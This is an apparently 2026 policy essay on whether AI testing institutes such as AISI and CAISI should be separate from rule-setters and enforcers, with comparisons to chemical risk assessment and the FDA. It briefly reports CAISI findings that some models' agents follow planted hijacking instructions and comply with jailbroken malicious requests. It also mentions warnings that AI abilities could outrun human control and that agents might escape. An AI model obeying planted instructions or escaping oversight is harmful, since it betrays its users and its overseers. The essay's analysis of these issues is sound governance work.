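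The committee wanted a clear distinction between the functions but not necessarily separate agencies. An industry group had proposed a central science panel that would assess risks for all the regulators. The committee feared that complete separation would cut off communication between scientists and decision-makers, and that regulators would still need their own scientists to use the panel's work. It recommended that each agency publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance, submit it to independent scientists before any major action, and follow common guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence.

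Those gaps can affect a risk estimate more than the data do. In 1978 the council reviewed the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats. Depending on how scientists extrapolated from rats to people, the expected number of cancers in the US population ranged from less than one to more than a million. The 1983 committee therefore accepted that assessment contains policy choices, and wanted agencies to make those choices openly and before a particular case depended on them.

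The council qualified the distinction in 2009 in *Science and Decisions*, a report for the Environmental Protection Agency. By then some assessments had taken decades, and many were of little help to decision-makers. The 2009 committee kept the distinction but proposed that decision-makers, scientists and affected groups first agree on the problem and the options. Scientists would then assess the risk under each option, and decision-makers would choose an option but have no say in the findings. On this approach a minister could ask AISI to compare a public release with a release to vetted security firms, but could not ask it to lower a score.

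Neither report shows that an AI testing institute and a rule-setter must be separate organisations. That conclusion depends on the four premises.

### Accepting risk as a political choice

Suppose releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital network from 2 to 3 per cent, but would also help hospitals find flaws in their software. No test can determine whether the benefit is worth the extra percentage point. The people who bear the risk can vote out a government, but not the director of a laboratory.

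Ministers routinely have to answer to MPs, and AISI's dealings with Parliament illustrate how its position differs. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting requested in July, almost two months earlier. One slow reply proves little, and AISI did appear before MPs on 13 October, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

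The main objection to separation is that ministers can't draw a usable line without the testers. A minister might decide that a release may add no more than one percentage point to the risk of a serious attack. Somebody then has to work out which test result corresponds to that limit, which requires assumptions about the attackers, their targets and the likely damage. Few ministers could tell if one of those assumptions had doubled the estimate. The institute also limits the minister's choice if it offers only three possible lines, because it has already excluded the others.

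This objection weakens the first premise but does not defeat it. An institute can draft the options and explain their consequences, as long as the minister chooses between them and defends the choice. But the premise only supports barring the institute from setting the line. It still allows the institute to judge when the line is crossed, provided the line is precise. If a minister had fixed a cyber line at 50 completed runs out of 100, with a stated computing budget, AISI could count the runs and announce that a model was over the line without making any political choice.

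### The stake of a body that owns the line

Suppose AISI had set such a line itself, and several developers had delayed products because of it. A year later, its staff build a simulation with active defenders and find that the delayed models would have failed against most real companies. Because that finding would show that AISI had put the line in the wrong place, its staff would have a reason to repeat the experiment before publishing, or to look for a setting in which the models did better. If the line had instead been too lax and missed a danger, they would have similar reasons to defend it.

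Anthropic reinterpreted its own capability line after testing Claude Opus 4.7. This is an example of a rule's author responding to awkward results, but Anthropic also wanted to sell the model, so the case can't show how a public body with no product would behave.

The objection to this argument is that every assessor has a stake of some kind. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its work includes developing and testing mitigations, so it may have to test a safeguard that its own staff helped to design. It also wants to keep its access to models. Having another body set the line would remove neither interest. There is also no public evidence that AISI or the NSA has skewed a result to protect a line, but AISI does not set one and the NSA's tests are secret.

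The second premise is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Unlike the first, it also counts against letting an institute judge individual models. An institute that had ruled a model below the line would have a stake in every later test of that model, even if someone else had drawn the line.

### Whether a handover makes findings easier to check

An assessor that passes its findings to another body has to write down enough for that body to use them. Suppose the line is a 50 per cent success rate, and AISI reports that a model completed 3 of 10 attacks. A regulator might decide that the model is over the line because ten runs are too few to exclude a true rate of 50 per cent. The developer can then dispute AISI's count or the regulator's treatment of uncertainty. If one body only announced that the model was over the line, the developer would not know which of the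 two to challenge. Anthropic had a similar complaint in June, when the government restricted Fable 5 without explaining its concern in writing.

But most of this benefit comes from publication. Two agencies that exchange classified papers are no easier to check than one that keeps its papers classified, and a single agency that publishes its tests, data and reasoning is easier to check than either. The 1983 committee relied on written public assessments produced within agencies that also made the rules.

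Separation can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. After an attack, the institute could say it had only measured the model's capabilities, the minister could say the advice had been unclear, and the regulator could say the model had not breached any limit. The third premise is therefore a good reason to publish each step of a decision, but a weak reason to create another organisation.

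### What separation costs

Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days. Suppose a separate assessor adds five days to every review, and its only benefit is preventing mistaken 18-day suspensions. It would have to prevent one for every 3.6 models it reviewed to recover the lost time, and nobody has claimed that false alarms are that common.

Preventing missed dangers could justify a much higher cost. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in extra cybercrime, or roughly $186 million a day. On that figure, keeping such a model from the public for one day would be worth more than AISI spends in a year. The estimate is very rough, but even if it is many times too high, avoiding one mistake could still be valuable.

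This saving depends on the second body catching mistakes. If AISI measures and a minister sets the line, only one body does each task, and nobody repeats the measurement. Errors will be caught only if the body that receives the findings employs people who can question them, and such people are scarce. The fourth premise therefore holds only for some forms of separation.

### The Commons committee's proposal

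The fullest British version of the argument is in *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But according to the summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

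The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, four of which bear on how roles should be divided. Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds (gap I). It has no statutory power to obtain models (gap II), no independent verification of developers' safety claims (gap III), and no power to restrict or halt a deployment (gap VII).

To fill them, the committee would divide the work three ways. It wants decisions about acceptable risk to "rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI would supply technical evidence for those decisions. A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

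Suppose ministers decide that no publicly available model may let a novice take over a hospital network. A developer plans to release a model that it considers safe:

1. The developer has to substantiate its claim and give independent evaluators meaningful access to the model.
2. AISI provides evidence about what models of this kind can do.
3. The regulator compares the evidence with the ministers' limit. If the risk is too high, it delays the release or demands better safeguards.
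4. If the developer later changes the model's abilities, safeguards or use in a material way, the assessment starts again.

In this example, the regulator judges whether the line has been crossed, because it can't delay a release for breaching a limit without first deciding that the limit applies. AISI would remain an adviser.

The proposal fits the first premise well, since elected ministers would decide how much risk to accept. It also gives someone a duty to act, and extends that duty to training and testing, where several of the incidents of 2026 began. The difficulty comes between the first decision and the second, because someone must turn a rule such as "May not let a novice take over a hospital network" into a test, and whoever does so will decide much of what the rule means. If AISI writes the test, it becomes part of the rule-setting that the committee wants to keep separate from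 it, but the regulator would need many of the same specialists to do the job.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. The government by convention replies to a select committee within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027. The measures 10 Downing Street announced on 1 December do not include a new regulator.

Australia has moved further in the same direction. On 10 November its government proposed mandatory standards for frontier AI companies and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee then recommended more money for the country's AI Safety Institute and "employee-like access" to developers for independent evaluators. It also wanted to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity,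 though regulators could still investigate the same events themselves. American pilots have similar protection when they report to NASA. None of these Australian proposals is law yet.

### Research centres as assessors for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy memo of 9 October 2026, objects that the June order lets the Director of the NSA both set the standard and make the final determination about each model. The order's wording is less clear than that, but this is its most likely effect. The memo mainly argues that nobody outside has both the expertise and the standing to catch mistakes.

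The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense designate qualified federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, while federal agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that work for the government under long-term agreements. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors test a service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

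| Act | June order, on the memo's reading | With research centres | Commons committee's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | NSA Director | NSA Director | Ministers |
| Measuring | National security agencies | Research centres | AISI and independent evaluators |
| Line judgment | NSA Director | Federal agencies | New regulator |
| Enforcing | Nobody | Nobody | New regulator |

The British committee would stop the testers from setting or enforcing the capability line. Under the American memo, the government's security agencies would still set the line and judge whether it has been crossed, but the assessment would move elsewhere.

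The centres have clear advantages as assessors. They have secure facilities, staff with experience in AI and cyber security, and existing defence contracts, which is why the memo calls the added cost manageable. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

An assessor can be independent of developers, however, without being independent of the rule-setter. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would designate the assessors. One of the centres named in the memo, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, is sponsored by the NSA. Such a centre might catch a technical error in the NSA's standard, but it would have to tell its main customer that the standard was wrong. A centre with another sponsor, or a panel drawn from several centres, would be a better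 check.

The memo applies the same principle to the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. It proposes that NIST consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company that failed to get access could then check its case against those criteria. Publishing them would cost little and would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

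### The case for joining the roles

A separate rule-setter would need people who can test frontier models, and they are hard to find. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, Mint reported. If a new regulator needed even 30 such people to question AISI's findings and answer developers' objections, that would equal almost a third of AISI's technical workforce. Some of them would probably come from AISI.

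The US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 illustrate what happens when the rule-setters lack this expertise. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved, so the answer to every request would be no. He added that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball's prediction was too strong, since GPT-5.6 did get its broad launch, but his account supports the view that officials can't write a good standard when cut off from the people who run the tests.

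The second reason is speed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that one American body set standards, choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and test new models before release. In The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he said an ordinary government agency "would not be able to move fast enough". His example is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. The AI industry would fund the proposed body, and participation would be voluntary at first.

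Hassabis runs one of the companies that this body would test, and the body would depend on those companies for its budget. FINRA, his example, also does not have sole control over its rules, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews them. A similar arrangement for AI would let specialists draft capability lines quickly while a public authority decided whether to accept them.

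Third, testers design better tests when they know what decision they are informing. The 2009 report made this point about chemicals, and Gekker and colleagues make it about AI. If a regulator must decide whether to allow banks early access to a model, it needs tests that include a bank's defences, not just a score on general cyber tasks. Joint planning at the start can give testers this knowledge without merging the two bodies, as the 2009 committee proposed.

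Finally, findings may have no effect if nobody has to act on them. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. When AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, for example, no public body had a duty to respond.

The United States has separated these roles in workplace safety since 1970. One institute, NIOSH, researches hazards and recommends limits, while a separate regulator, OSHA, sets the binding ones. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit for silica dust, which scars the lungs, but OSHA did not adopt that limit until 2016. Industry opposition and OSHA's duty to show that a limit is feasible caused part of the 42-year delay, so a merged agency might also have been slow. But NIOSH could not force a decision. A deadline for OSHA to accept a recommendation or publish its reasons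 for refusing would have addressed this more directly than a merger.

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single statutory body that could test new AI systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that none coordinates them, which leaves gaps. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor doubt that one body could know enough about every sector, from health care to legal services.

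This proposal joins testing to enforcement, but Parliament and ministers could still decide how much risk such a body should allow. It therefore conflicts with the second premise more than with the first. Ball's broader objection, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, is that a single licensing body would struggle to cover all the risks of such a general technology and would attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

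Scarce expertise and the need for speed are good reasons to keep testers close to the people who write and apply the rules, but not to let testers choose how much risk the public should accept. The 1983 arrangement, with separate functions and a written record but not necessarily separate agencies, would meet both concerns at a lower cost than a new regulator. It would do less to address the institute's stake in its own rulings.

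### AISI's move into drafting standards

While the committee was asking for a firmer boundary around AISI, the government was giving it a wider role. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations". On 28 April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026). The same day, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That would guide testers on how to measure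 models rather than tell developers how to behave.

On 30 November, AISI published a letter warning the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that developers were using AI to build their next models and that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. AISI was "highly uncertain" about this, according to passages Burnham read to MPs, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. It was firmer about safeguards, finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

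According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, AISI cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AISI acknowledged that many of its figures came from developers' own assessments. It also pointed out that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

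Downing Street describes the plan more ambitiously. AISI is to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has asked developers to work with AISI on them. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. The voluntary drafts and the international standards are probably the same documents, since both are due within weeks.

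AISI is proposing a text that others can change or ignore, so drafting these standards does not yet make it a rule-setter. Two of the three subjects also concern how developers work. For example, a standard might call for records of everything a developer's AI agents do during research, without naming a level of ability that is too dangerous. The third subject, risk management, is more likely to involve capability lines, because managing a risk includes deciding when it is too high.

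AISI could still become a rule-setter in practice. The G20 countries might adopt its wording because no other government has a draft ready, or a future British regulator might require developers to follow it. Ministers would then have formally approved the line, but AISI's staff would have made most of the choices behind it. The Commons committee instead wants ministers to decide first what is acceptable, informed by AISI's evidence.

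Burnham has offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, so AISI may soon test companies against standards it wrote partly with their help and data. If a developer met every requirement and its agents still escaped, the fault might lie in the standards AISI wrote, and AISI would be best placed to find it. Ministers could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing their own reasons for adopting or changing each standard, and by having someone other than its drafters review how well it works.

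## Independence from the government of the day

A separate regulator of the kind the Commons committee wants would still be part of the state, and ministers could still pressure it. A testing institute can be independent in three senses. Independence from developers means the companies whose models it tests can't sway its findings through money, jobs or access. Independence from the rule-setter means whoever wrote a capability line doesn't control the tests of whether a model has crossed it. Independence from ministers, or in the United States from the White House, means politicians can't dictate, delay or suppress the institute's conclusions.

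### Why political control matters more for an arbiter

Suppose a law sets the cyber line at 50 completed attacks out of 100 and delays any model that reaches it. AISI tests a model and counts 56. If AISI is an adviser and publishes that number, a minister who wants the model released can say a delay is unnecessary, but has to defend that view against the public result.

If AISI is an arbiter, its ruling triggers the delay. The minister then has a reason to press the director to reclassify seven of the successes as failures because of some technical fault. That would lower the count from 56 to 49, below the legal threshold of 50, and in effect move the line without a vote in Parliament. A government in dispute with a developer could also press for a ruling against the developer.

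Political control can damage an adviser too, because a minister who can suppress the figure of 56 never has to dispute it. An adviser therefore needs freedom to publish above all, while an arbiter also needs protection from dismissal.

### CAISI's leaders and the halt to its reports

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns could have stood aside from the tests of Anthropic's models that he would have overseen, and the administration could have checked his career before hiring him. Both points weaken the possible defence that removing him protected CAISI's independence from developers.

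His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI as well.

Between these departures, the administration stopped CAISI's public reports. The main account is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June carried by the Hindustan Times. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing while the government implemented the June order on frontier models. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies also wanted more say over testing. In May, White House officials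 had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

ABC News reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, since CAISI released findings on two Chinese models in July. A short pause might have been reasonable while agencies worked out which results to classify, but they finished their framework by 1 August and still had not published it in October.

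On 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from the president's own party, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter came before the questions from Congress that ABC News dates to August. On 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the halt and the removal of both directors. Khanna's questions describe Fall as ousted, but the same letter says he resigned, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced him out.

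### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier.

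Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News carried on 8 November, relies on these two officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. If the arrangement is informal, there may be no written limit on what White House staff can ask CAISI to change.

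Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might have findings altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, added that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Some evidence supports this view, because CAISI's distance from the president had left it with little influence. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before they went offline in June, but that its results had little effect on the decision.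 Presidential advisers and business leaders argued over the decision and settled it among themselves.

Both readings can be right, depending on CAISI's role. Nobody has to follow CAISI's advice, so as an adviser it benefits from access to the officials who make decisions. If CAISI ruled on capability lines, the same arrangement would give those officials a chance to influence its rulings. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell while CAISI's reports stay unpublished.

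### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a partial test of whether politics affects its findings, because the government had a clear preference about the results and CAISI did not need the developers' consent.

The first major report, on three models from DeepSeek, appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

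Lutnick drew a much wider conclusion, announcing that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The tests covered only one Chinese company, so they couldn't support conclusions about foreign AI in general, which includes French and Canadian models. Budd also went beyond the measurements when he wrote that the findings help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI tested the models on its own servers, and a company that does the same doesn't have to send data to a Chinese platform.

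The jailbreak comparison also has a technical weakness. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the 94 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. CAISI acknowledged this limit in a later report on another model. The hijacking result is easier to defend because it concerns an outsider who plants instructions in, say, an email that an honest user's agent then reads. That user is at risk even when running the model on a private server.

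NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, released on 17 July 2026, is less convenient for the administration. CAISI judged this Chinese model to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 helped with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models. But it may be harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested. An institute that wrote only what its government wanted to hear would probably have left out this possible strength and the narrow gap in capability.

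These findings are compatible with several policies. A narrow gap could be a reason to restrict Chinese models, strengthen American defences against them, or worry less about keeping American ones secret. NDTV reported that the administration was exploring restrictions. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued that regulation should address security risks rather than shield American companies from competition.

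Political influence is easier to see in what CAISI tests and publishes. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and the DeepSeek report included such results. Khanna cites press reports that CAISI later stopped publishing such results, and the key findings on GLM-5.2 contain none. The other release that July, a joint assessment with AISI, found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. No comparable report on an American model appears to have come out during the halt. Even if every published figure is accurate, readers can't judge how dangerous American models are from reports on Chinese models alone.

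### AISI and the abolition of its ministry

AISI has been part of a government department since it began. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which means independence from developers. DSIT also said AISI would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, companies and the public, wording that leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

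When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, the Cabinet Office took over AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use more AI. The Cabinet Office therefore both oversees the testing institute and promotes AI, as the Commerce Department does in the United States. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

DSIT had not been a neutral home either. James Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who thought the old department was too much in thrall to American technology companies. The more immediate danger may be losing staff. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

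The move could also increase AISI's influence by bringing it closer to the prime minister. Transformer reported that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. This dual role lets AISI present evidence directly to the prime minister, but it also gives one of AISI's leaders a political employer to satisfy.

No public rule appears to set who has the final say over what AISI publishes. AISI is a unit of a department, not a separate legal body, so ministers answer for its work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that "the government is publishing this report". The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether developers' safety tests were good enough.

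AISI has published findings that embarrassed developers and itself. Publishing a finding that embarrassed a minister would be a harder test of its independence. If AISI's staff thought some of the tests Narayan defended before MPs in July had been too short to be useful, it is unclear whether they could publish that view over his objection.

### What a statute could protect

Parliament or Congress could write protections into law. The table sets four of them against what happened to the two institutes.

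| Protection | What it could have changed | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with dismissal only for a stated cause | The removal of Burns after four days | Pressure to resign, or a post left empty |
| Duty to publish | CAISI's halt, and the doubt over AISI's reports | Secrecy exceptions broad enough to cover everything |
| Separate budget | Dependence on the department that promotes AI | Cuts by the legislature |
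| Reporting line to the legislature | Informal reporting to the White House as the main channel | Pressure from the legislators themselves |

If the institute only advises, the duty to publish would do the most to protect its independence. The law could require it to publish a summary of every evaluation within 30 days, with sensitive details in a classified annex and a written reason for anything withheld. That deadline looks practical, since CAISI released its GLM-5.2 findings nine days after completing the assessment.

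Transformer argues that the House bill to write CAISI into law would help protect it from politics, because a hostile administration could not easily abolish it. But the bill, as Transformer describes it, would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and money. A law that only guaranteed CAISI's existence would not have stopped the White House from removing Burns or halting the reports.

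American law also makes an arbiter harder to protect from dismissal than an adviser. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the single head of a powerful regulator. The Court left room for protecting some officials with limited duties and no policymaking power. That exception might cover the head of an advisory institute, but probably not someone who could block a model's release.

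Reporting to Congress would not solve the problem. In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit and let the head of its own audit office determine the spending cuts whenever the deficit was about to exceed the limit. That official was judging whether a line would be crossed, and the consequences were automatic. The Supreme Court struck the arrangement down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because an official whom Congress could remove was exercising executive power. A testing institute could therefore advise Congress independently of the president, but one that issued binding rulings would have to remain largely under the president's control.

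The British Parliament faces no such barrier and has created a similar arrangement for public finances. Ministers set the fiscal rules, and the Office for Budget Responsibility judges whether the government is on course to meet them. A 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it makes that judgment, and the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The chancellor can change a fiscal rule but can't order the office to report that the government has met it. However, outside economists can check the office's forecasts against public data, while outside experts couldn't check secret tests of a model in the same way.

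### The case for keeping ministers in charge

Elected politicians have a good reason to resist an institute they can't control. A ruling on a frontier model could affect national defence or relations with an ally, and ministers see intelligence about attackers that testers may not. A director with a ten-year term could make the same mistake repeatedly, and the protections against political interference would also stop ministers from removing that director.

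This argument strongly supports letting ministers decide what happens to a model, even when an institute has ruled that it is over the line. It is much weaker support for letting them control the finding, because voters can't judge a minister's decision without knowing the evidence behind it. If a minister allowed the release of the model that completed 56 attacks out of 100, the public could judge the minister's reasons only if AISI had been free to publish that result.

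## Agencies that test and approve: drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Outside AI, governments have long let one agency assess the evidence about a dangerous product and decide whether to permit it. In the United States, a separate agency does this for each of new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors. All three agencies have a legal power that AISI and CAISI lack, which is that a company can't sell the drug, put the airliner into service or run the reactor without their permission. But none of them carries out most of the tests itself.

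| | New drugs | Aircraft designs | Nuclear reactors since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The maker | The manufacturer, whose own staff also do much of the official checking | Mainly the applicant and its suppliers |
| Who sets the standard | Congress in outline, the regulator in detail | Congress in outline, the regulator in detail | Congress in outline, the regulator in detail |
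| Who decides | Food and Drug Administration | Federal Aviation Administration | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Who answers for errors | The maker in court, the regulator before Congress | The manufacturer and airline in court, the regulator before Congress | The operator, up to a legal limit, and the regulator before Congress |

### How the FDA approves a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls a new drug from before the first human trial until after it goes on sale:

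1. The maker sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a plan for human trials. It then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trials on hold.
2. The maker pays for and runs the trials, which usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA often advises on their design.
3. The maker applies for approval and hands over the data. FDA doctors and statisticians analyse the data again, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. In difficult cases, the FDA also consults a panel of outside experts.
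4. The FDA approves the drug or explains what evidence is missing.
5. After approval, the FDA monitors side effects and can demand new warnings or further studies, or withdraw its approval.

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA decides what counts as substantial evidence for each disease, so it writes part of the standard it applies.

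The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed the danger in this. One of the drug's two large trials suggested that it slowed patients' decline, but the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked outside experts whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June by a different route, which accepts an indirect sign of benefit. The sign it accepted was the removal of protein deposits from the brain. Three of the experts resigned in protest, and the maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024.

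The second route was lawful, and the FDA ordered a further trial, but the agency chose that route after seeing the existing results. Anthropic did something similar when it reinterpreted its own capability line after testing Claude Opus 4.7. Unlike Anthropic, the FDA had no product to sell, so aducanumab is some evidence that a public body can also adjust its standard after seeing results.

### Two errors that draw unequal blame

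The FDA can make a mistake by approving a drug that harms people, or by delaying or refusing one that would have helped them. Both mistakes can kill, but the victims of a harmful drug can be identified from medical records and can hire lawyers, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it would have saved them.

Suppose a new heart drug has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and preventing 1,000 deaths a year, and a 10 per cent chance of causing 2,000 deaths before the FDA withdraws it. One more year of trials would show which is true. Waiting would result in an expected 900 deaths (0.9 × 1,000), and approving now would result in an expected 200 (0.1 × 2,000). An official who counted every death equally would approve the drug now. But if the public blames the official more than four and a half times as much for each death the drug causes as for each death from delay,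 waiting is safer for the official.

Frances Kelsey became the best-known American drug reviewer because she held up the sedative thalidomide from 1960 by asking its American distributor for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. A reviewer would be unlikely to get a medal for approving a good drug six months early.

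The imbalance can shrink when the victims of delay can identify themselves. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and later that month the agency issued quicker procedures for drugs to treat life-threatening illnesses. Pressure from industry can also push towards approval. David Graham, an FDA safety officer for almost 20 years, described his employer as an institution "whose mission is to approve drugs and make industry happy", according to *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* His complaint is evidence against the view that approvers always lean towards delay, though he was a committed critic and his complaint concerns only one part of the agency's work.

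### What applicants' fees changed

Slow reviews were a serious problem by the late 1980s. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA committed to performance goals for its reviews. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the fee law and 9.9 months after another law in 2012.

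The fees probably account for much of the drop in approval times, because they paid for more reviewers. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the fee law. Later gains are harder to attribute to the fees, since Congress also created faster routes to approval.

Companies now pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. The agency's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that fees covered $1.36 billion, or 77 per cent, of the $1.76 billion spent on reviews in the 2025 financial year. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million that year, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*.

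Companies pay the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA later decides, so the fee doesn't buy approval. They also pay a yearly fee of about $400,000 for each approved product, but this gives the FDA little financial incentive to approve more. The law fixes a revenue target for the whole programme and the FDA sets the fees to meet it, so an extra approval mostly spreads the same total over more products.

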